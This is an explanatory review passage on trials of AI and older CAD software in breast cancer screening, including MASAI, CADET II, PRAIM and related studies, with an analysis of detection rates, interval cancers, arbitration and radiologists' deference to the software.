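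Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could examine the dismissals more closely because they used old mammograms with over three years of follow-up. The study, in which Google researchers took part, covered 45,602 women from two British centres. Google's AI replaced the second reader, and 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that required it. The table shows how many later cancers the original screen would have caught:

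| Share caught | Two human readers: flagged | Recalled after arbitration | Human and AI: flagged | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| 235 cancers found at next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

A human reader paired with AI flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, more than twice as many as two human readers did. Only 12 of these were still flagged after arbitration, compared with 8 for the human pair, so arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers earlier.

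The arbitrators dismissed the AI's flags for 84 women who had cancer and whose tumour's location was known. In 36 of these cases, the AI had not marked the tumour, so the arbitrators may have been right to reject the spot it did mark. In 24 cases it had marked only the tumour, and in 20 it had marked the tumour and other places. Arbitration also removed most of the AI's false alarms. Final specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% with two human readers, and overall sensitivity was 49.2% and 48.0%, respectively. These sensitivities are low because the follow-up lasted 39 months.

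### An alert after a normal reading

In Germany, individual radiologists could choose whether to use AI in double reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Some of its authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report using Vara's image viewer, and to the control group if neither did.

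The software scored every examination and labelled just over half of them "normal". An alert appeared only if the software rated an examination among the most suspicious and the radiologist had already judged it unsuspicious. The alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough for an alert, which appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but 204 is an upper limit, because the other reader might have flagged some of them anyway. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many cancers were among them.

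The "normal" label could encourage readers to clear an examination too quickly. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 labelled examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 among the 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). Reassurance could explain this difference, but it should also reduce recalls, and the recall rate for labelled examinations was slightly higher in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8). With only 45 cancers and no random assignment, the data cannot show whether the label caused the difference in detection. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on labelled examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor an alert, but this may only mean that the labelled ones were easier.

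### Choosing when to use the AI

Radiologists' choice of viewer skewed the comparison between the groups more generally. Radiologists could see the labels in the worklist before opening an examination. Some read the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a convenient zoom function. This put more of the suspicious examinations, and so more of the cancers, in the control group.

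Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given their readers and label. The estimated detection rate was then 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

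Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so about half of the estimated gain depends on the correction. Simulations and a test with a placebo intervention suggested that the correction worked, but it can adjust only for recorded reasons for choosing a viewer. The alerts account for at most 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. If the true gain was 1.0 per 1,000, some of it must have come from something else, though the weighting makes the two figures only roughly comparable. More than half of the gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. As with CAD, it is uncertain how much the women benefited from these extra diagnoses.

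### When the AI gives its opinion first

The German radiologists had to reach their own decisions before the alert appeared. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse order, in which four radiologists, acting as second readers, saw marks before deciding. The mammograms came from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, a random draw determined whether the radiologist saw marks from an AI program or from one of five human first readers, and whether she was told which. She could accept, reject or add marks, and her decision was final.

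The researchers had set the program to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers, which left it with a lower specificity (71.5%, compared with 84.5%). Counting each breast separately, the share of correct decisions was:

| | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| After the second reader | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first than when a human did. But in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high after an AI opinion as after a human one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Sossavi and colleagues conclude that second readers were better at correcting the AI's errors than those of human first readers.

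Both results can be true because the AI gave them more errors to correct. Suppose that second readers correct 30% of human errors and 46% of AI errors, which is twice the odds, and that they spoil 5% of correct opinions from either source:

| Per 1,000 breasts | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first opinions | 260 | 155 |
| Corrected by the second reader | 120 | 47 |
| Still wrong | 140 | 108 |
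| Correct opinions spoiled | 37 | 42 |
| Wrong in the end | 177 | 150 |

Second readers correct more than twice as many errors when the AI reads first as when a human does, but more errors remain. Final accuracy is 82.3% with AI first and 85.0% with a human first. Both figures are fairly close to the real results.

### What this means for deference to machines

The odds ratio may reflect how easy the AI's errors were to recognise, rather than radiologists distrusting machines more than colleagues. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on large, benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. A human first reader is unlikely to flag an obviously harmless calcification. A harmless finding that has misled one radiologist will often mislead another, as the theory of correlated errors predicts. The model adjusted for whether the first opinion was wrong but not for how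 hard the error was to spot.

The second readers' scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct AI flags on cancers, while they dismissed no correct flags from human first readers. Final sensitivity was 85.2% with AI first and 90.7% with a human first, although the AI and human first readers had been about equally sensitive on their own. If the second readers had accepted all 13 flags, sensitivity with AI first would have been about 92%. A single odds ratio does not show this, because it combines correctly rejected false alarms with wrongly rejected cancers.

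Second readers seemed to be more critical when they knew who had read first. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI, and in 13.6% when they did not. Because readers were given this information at random, the difference is better evidence about their attitudes than the comparison between AI errors and human errors. But for six of the 13 dismissed cancers, the radiologist did not know that the AI had made the marks, so open distrust of machines cannot explain all the dismissals.

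The experiment therefore counts against the idea that radiologists defer to a machine more than to a person, but it does not show that they judge independently. Second readers left 201 of the first readers' 394 false alarms uncorrected and found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed. Because the same radiologists did no unaided readings, the experiment cannot show how many of these errors they would have made anyway. They had read a summary of the AI's typical failures beforehand, and they had no earlier mammograms for comparison. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who did follow wrong suggestions, had first seen a training set in which every suggestion was correct. Whether radiologists defer to software probably depends on what they have learned to expect from it.

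### When a second reader adds protection

A second opinion is most useful when the reader forms it before learning the first. Blinding ensures this when both readers are human, and the German alert came close because it appeared only after the radiologist had made a decision. An arbitration panel is harder to keep independent because its members usually know who flagged the examination.

The second reader also has to notice different cancers. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the eight cancers that the AI missed averaged 10 mm and included no asymmetries. The 15 that at least one human first reader missed averaged 16 mm, and four were asymmetries. These are few cancers, but the results agree with other evidence that AI tends to miss smaller cancers than people do.

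Readers who notice different things will also disagree more often about harmless findings. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation with 275,900 cases, estimated that replacing one reader with AI would raise the arbitration rate from 3.3% to 12.3% but reduce the human workload by at least 30%. The increase depends on the software's cut-off and on local rules. In a Norwegian simulation, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, the share of examinations sent to consensus rose only from 8.8% to 10.4% when the AI flagged as many examinations as an average radiologist. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrations rose by 142% at a centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at one that already arbitrated every recall. A cut-off may also need adjusting after installation,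 as happened when British services tried Google's program on current examinations in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

Radiologists may take warnings more seriously when there are fewer of them and more are correct. About 9% of the alerts that German radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, and the radiologists accepted almost half of the alerts. In Stockholm, 1% of the examinations that only the AI flagged led to a cancer diagnosis, and the panel recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women. The two tasks differed, because accepting an alert in Germany led only to a consensus meeting, while the Stockholm panel decided whether to recall the woman.

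Finally, a correct flag has to be able to change the outcome. The either-reader rule guarantees this, but under it one radiologist and AI would have recalled 8.9% of the women in Stockholm instead of 2.8%. A panel can avoid most of those recalls, but it may also dismiss cancers that only the second reader found. It could weigh the flags better if it followed up the women it dismissed and learned how often each kind of flag had been right in its own programme.

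## Randomised trials of CAD and AI against two human readers

Where two people read every mammogram, software can be useful without finding extra cancers. If one reader with software misses no more cancers than two readers without it, the programme needs fewer radiologists. Two large randomised trials tested this, one with CAD in England and one with AI reading software in Sweden.

### CAD in place of the second reader

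In the English trial, CADET II, Gilbert and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. About 29,000 women had their films read both ways, so the main comparison was between two readings of the same mammograms. The other two groups had only about 1,000 women each. If readers did not know which group a woman was in, they could not be sure that anyone else would check her films, so they had a reason to search carefully.

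| Women read both ways | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 21.1% | 18.0% |

CADET II was an equivalence trial, designed to show that two methods perform about equally well. Such a trial has to be precise, because a small one could miss a real difference. Pairing, with each woman's mammograms read both ways, made CADET II much more precise. The 227 cancers are apparently those found by at least one method, so both methods found 170, only the two readers found another 29, and only the single reader with CAD found the other 28. Allowing for chance, a single reader with CAD could have found between 8% fewer and 7% more cancers than two readers. Splitting the same women into two separate groups would have widened that range to between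 about 24% fewer and 32% more.

The sensitivities in the table are too high because they leave out cancers that both methods missed. The increase in recalls is better established. A single reader with CAD recalled about 50 more women per 10,000 than two readers did, a small but statistically significant difference.

The two methods found nearly equal numbers of cancers, but they missed different ones. Yee reports in *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities* that two readers were better at finding cancers that distort the surrounding tissue, while a single reader with CAD was better at finding asymmetric densities. Only 57 cancers were found by one method and missed by the other, so chance could explain much of this pattern.

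### Why CAD did better than in the American registries

Fenton and Lehman had compared single readers with and without CAD. CADET II had no group in which one person read without CAD, so it could not show directly whether CAD helped the reader, but CAD's effect can be estimated indirectly. If a second reader adds 10% to the number of cancers found, as in the meta-analysis that Gilbert and colleagues cite, one reader alone would have found about 181 cancers in CADET II. The 198 found with CAD would then be a gain of 9%, with a plausible range of 2% to 18%. But if the second reader added only 4%, the low end of the published estimates, CAD's gain would be under 4% and could easily be zero.

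An earlier British study of 6,111 women was less favourable to CAD. Ridley reports in *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* that CAD increased the sensitivity of single reading by 1.3%, while a second reader increased it by 8.2%. If cancer was about as common as in CADET II, CAD found roughly one extra cancer and the second reader roughly four, so the study is too small to contradict that trial.

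Trial readers also work under better conditions than most. They are usually trained and know that researchers will examine their decisions, so they are more likely to finish an unaided search before displaying the marks. Before the trial, Gilbert told Diagnostic Imaging that the single reader with CAD should also have access to arbitration, because another radiologist could prevent some unnecessary recalls. In the United States, there was usually no second radiologist to overrule a reader who accepted a false mark.

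### How MASAI used AI

Kristina Lång of Lund University led the Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which enrolled women within the national screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, according to a copy of the trial registration in BiotechHunter's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*. The radiologists saw the scores and marks before deciding whether to recall the woman, whereas the German radiologists had to commit themselves before an alert appeared. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

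About 90% of examinations in the AI group had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This accounts for nearly all the saving in work. If 12% of examinations need two readers and the rest need one, radiologists do 1.12 readings per woman instead of 2, a 44% reduction.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the trial's successive reports. The first covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. In the full trial the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and the number of readings fell by 44%. These reports could not show whether the radiologists were missing fewer cancers, because that required two years of follow-up.

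### No worse, but not clearly better

The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in a paper by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Of the 105,934 women randomised, the analysis excluded 19. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the underlying counts:

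| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening led to more interval cancers. A non-inferiority trial sets a limit in advance on how much worse the new method may be, then checks whether the data rule out anything beyond that limit. MASAI allowed a 20% increase, which at the control group's rate would mean about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women. The limit is a judgement about what is tolerable, and a programme might accept this increase in return for halving its reading work.

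The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so MASAI passed. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end above that limit.

The trial did not establish a reduction, because the same confidence interval means that the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The difference of 11 cases is smaller than the typical chance variation between two groups of this size (p = 0.41). Yet a headline in AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, presented the reduction as a finding, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gave it equal prominence. The 12% figure correctly describes the women in the trial but is weak evidence about other women. A trial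 with MASAI's interval cancer rates would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds with AI. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without it, 38 versus 48 at stage T2 or above (larger than 2 cm, or more advanced), and 43 versus 59 of subtypes other than luminal A, which generally has the best prognosis. This is encouraging, but the categories overlap, so the differences are not independent evidence. Gommers and colleagues present the comparisons as descriptive only, and chance could account for each difference.

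The cost of AI-supported screening is also uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Norwegian modelling suggested that AI could be cost-effective if it prevented even a small share of missed cancers, and the reduction in MASAI exceeded that share. But that reduction is itself uncertain, so any cost estimate based on it is too. The savings in radiologists' time are much more certain.

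### Higher sensitivity and possible overdiagnosis

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and a lower recall threshold does not explain it. If we treat each group as one reader in the simple signal detection model, the control group would have had to increase false recalls from 1.5% to about 2.6% of women without cancer to reach a sensitivity of 80.5%. The AI group reached that sensitivity with a false recall rate of about 1.5%. At Fenton's seven facilities, by contrast, a greater willingness to recall could explain the whole change.

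Sensitivity in MASAI is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if screening misses just as many cancers that would soon cause harm. If AI had found its 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 of 431, or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement would therefore remain even if none of the extra cancers would have caused symptoms within two years.

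Because women were randomly assigned, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra cancers, but probably not all. Many of the rest would presumably have been found at the next screen, in which case AI led to an earlier diagnosis. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman.

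Ductal carcinoma in situ raises this concern most directly. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports that sensitivity for in-situ cancer was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it. These percentages and the interval-cancer counts imply that screening found 68 in-situ cancers with AI and 45 without it, so detection rose by about half while measured sensitivity fell slightly. As in Lehman's registry study, a missed in-situ cancer rarely causes symptoms soon enough to count as a miss.

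The other 53 extra cancers were invasive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra detections suggest benefit rather than overdiagnosis because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to find such cancers. But a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused trouble may also be small and confined to the breast, so these features cannot distinguish benefit from overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as outcomes.

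If AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers among women in the AI group at the next screening round. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study that round and the longer-term incidence of advanced cancer.

### Misses among low-scoring examinations

Screening with AI could find more cancers overall while missing some that two unaided readers would have found. This risk is greatest for examinations with a score of 1 to 9, because only one radiologist reads them instead of two, and that radiologist knows the software has rated cancer unlikely. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software, Transpara, correctly classifies most cancers found at screening but only about half of interval cancers.

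Invented numbers for 10,000 women with 60 cancers show how a gain could conceal such losses:

| | Score 1–9 | Score 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cancers present | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Found by two readers without AI | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Found with AI support | 3 | 49 | 52 |

AI support finds four more cancers, but two women with low scores are diagnosed later than they would otherwise have been. The interval cancer rate in MASAI limits how large such losses could have been, because fast-growing cancers that radiologists miss will usually appear within two years. The rate cannot show how the misses were distributed, and slow-growing cancers might not appear until the next screen.

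The researchers can answer part of this question with the trial's own images. Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the same software on the control group's examinations. This will let them compare low-scoring examinations read by one radiologist with AI to those read by two radiologists without it. Random assignment makes these groups comparable. The researchers are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

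### One program in one country

According to The Straits Times, the researchers acknowledge that MASAI tested only one AI program with one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. Experience could affect the result in either direction. Experienced readers may be better at rejecting wrong marks, as the very experienced readers were in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but less experienced readers may gain more from correct ones.

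Kalyan Sivasailam, founder of an Indian company that makes radiology AI, told the news agency PTI that the result would be hard to reproduce in India, Telegraph India reports. The country has no organised national screening programme, its equipment is fragmented, and image quality varies greatly between hospitals. An AI program's performance can also differ between more similar places. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone and found an average AUC of 0.89. They estimated that the AUC in a new setting could plausibly lie between 0.73 and 0.96, and concluded that each programme should test the software on its own examinations before using it.

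Double reading in the Swedish trial's control group does not seem to have been unusually poor, so a weak comparison alone does not explain AI support's good results. The two readers found 73.8% of cancers, compared with about 70–72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Another limit is that enrolment lasted only 20 months, which is long enough for radiologists to get used to the software but too short to show how they will read after many years with it. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening, so their records could show whether the results last.

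### Other trials

MASAI appears to be the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography reading with published results. Allegretto described it as the only one in January 2026, and Ciurescu and colleagues, who searched the literature up to the end of 2025, found no other. Sánchez, who updated his search in August 2026, also relies only on MASAI for randomised evidence in mammography, but his review is weaker evidence that no other trial exists because he selected studies for relevance and did not try to list them all.

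Studies with other designs mostly also suggest that AI increases detection, but by less. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found that detection was 22% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 8% to 37%). For MASAI and two trials that compared readings of the same women, the pooled increase was 13%, but the interval ran from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that confounding would tend to produce this pattern of larger and more precise gains in studies without random assignment. But MASAI, which was randomised, found an increase of 29% on its own, so weak study design cannot be the only reason for large gains.

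British results published in 2026 do not provide a second test of MASAI's main outcome. Pickover (2026), in *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases*, reports that a trial called MIA found AI could increase detection by 10.4%, but detection alone does not show whether interval cancers would fall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with AI and estimated 17.7% more detections and 32% less reading time. Its test on current examinations did not affect the women's care, so it could not show how radiologists would behave when the software's output affected care.

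A much larger trial began in England in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Citizen's report of the same title (2026) says it will run at 30 sites. Women in England are screened every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear. In the British study by Warren and colleagues, about 3 women in 1,000 had an interval cancer. At that rate, two randomly assigned groups of 350,000 would be just large enough to have a good chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

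Randomised trials of software for colonoscopy also found more abnormalities. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The gain in the smaller trial came mainly from adenomas under 10 mm. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer, so, as in MASAI, the benefit to patients is harder to show than the increase in detection. Both trials compared doctors with and without software, not one doctor using software with two doctors.

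### Why AI did better than CAD

Better software is probably a large part of the explanation. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled nine studies of AI reading alone and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. In 10,000 women with 60 cancers, such a program would flag 44 of the cancers and about 755 women without cancer. The older CAD in the earlier example marked 45 cancers, but also marked about 6,400 examinations without cancer. A woman flagged by the AI would have a 5.5% chance of cancer, compared with 0.7% for a woman whose examination carried CAD marks. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of women, but an eightfold difference would still be large after allowing for considerable error.

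Fewer false marks would help even if the software found no additional cancers. A radiologist has more reason to take a mark seriously if one in 20 marked examinations contains cancer than if one in 140 does.

Unlike CAD, triage assigns two readers to the examinations in which the second is most likely to find something. In the invented MASAI example, one in 19 examinations with a score of 10 contains cancer, compared with about one in 1,100 of the others. Each radiologist can also detect more cancers without more false recalls by recalling more readily at a score of 10 and less readily below it, as the ideal reader does in the laboratory example. Laboratory experiments on rare targets suggest that radiologists may also search the high-scoring group more thoroughly.

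Triage depends on good software, however. If a programme had used the older CAD's marks to decide which examinations needed a second reader, nearly two thirds would still have gone to two people. Reading work would have fallen by about 18% instead of 44%, and cancers would have been little more common in the group read twice than in the rest.

How a screening programme uses the software may also matter. In ScreenTrustCAD, in Stockholm, AI replaced one of two independent readers and detection rose by only 4%. A panel decided whether to act on the software's findings there, whereas MASAI radiologists could use the score and marks in their own reading. The software and study designs also differed, so this comparison cannot show which arrangement is better. MASAI tested triage, scores and marks together, so it cannot separate their effects.

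The baseline of two readers explains some of the contrast between MASAI and CAD's American record, but it did not favour AI, because two readers are harder to beat than one. Against the same baseline, CAD was about equal in CADET II, with a plausible range from 8% fewer detections to 7% more, while the range for AI support in MASAI was 9% to 51% more. The gap between CAD and AI remains, but it is smaller than a comparison of MASAI with the American registries would suggest. Neither trial included a group read by one radiologist without software, so neither measured what software adds to single reading, which is standard in the United States.
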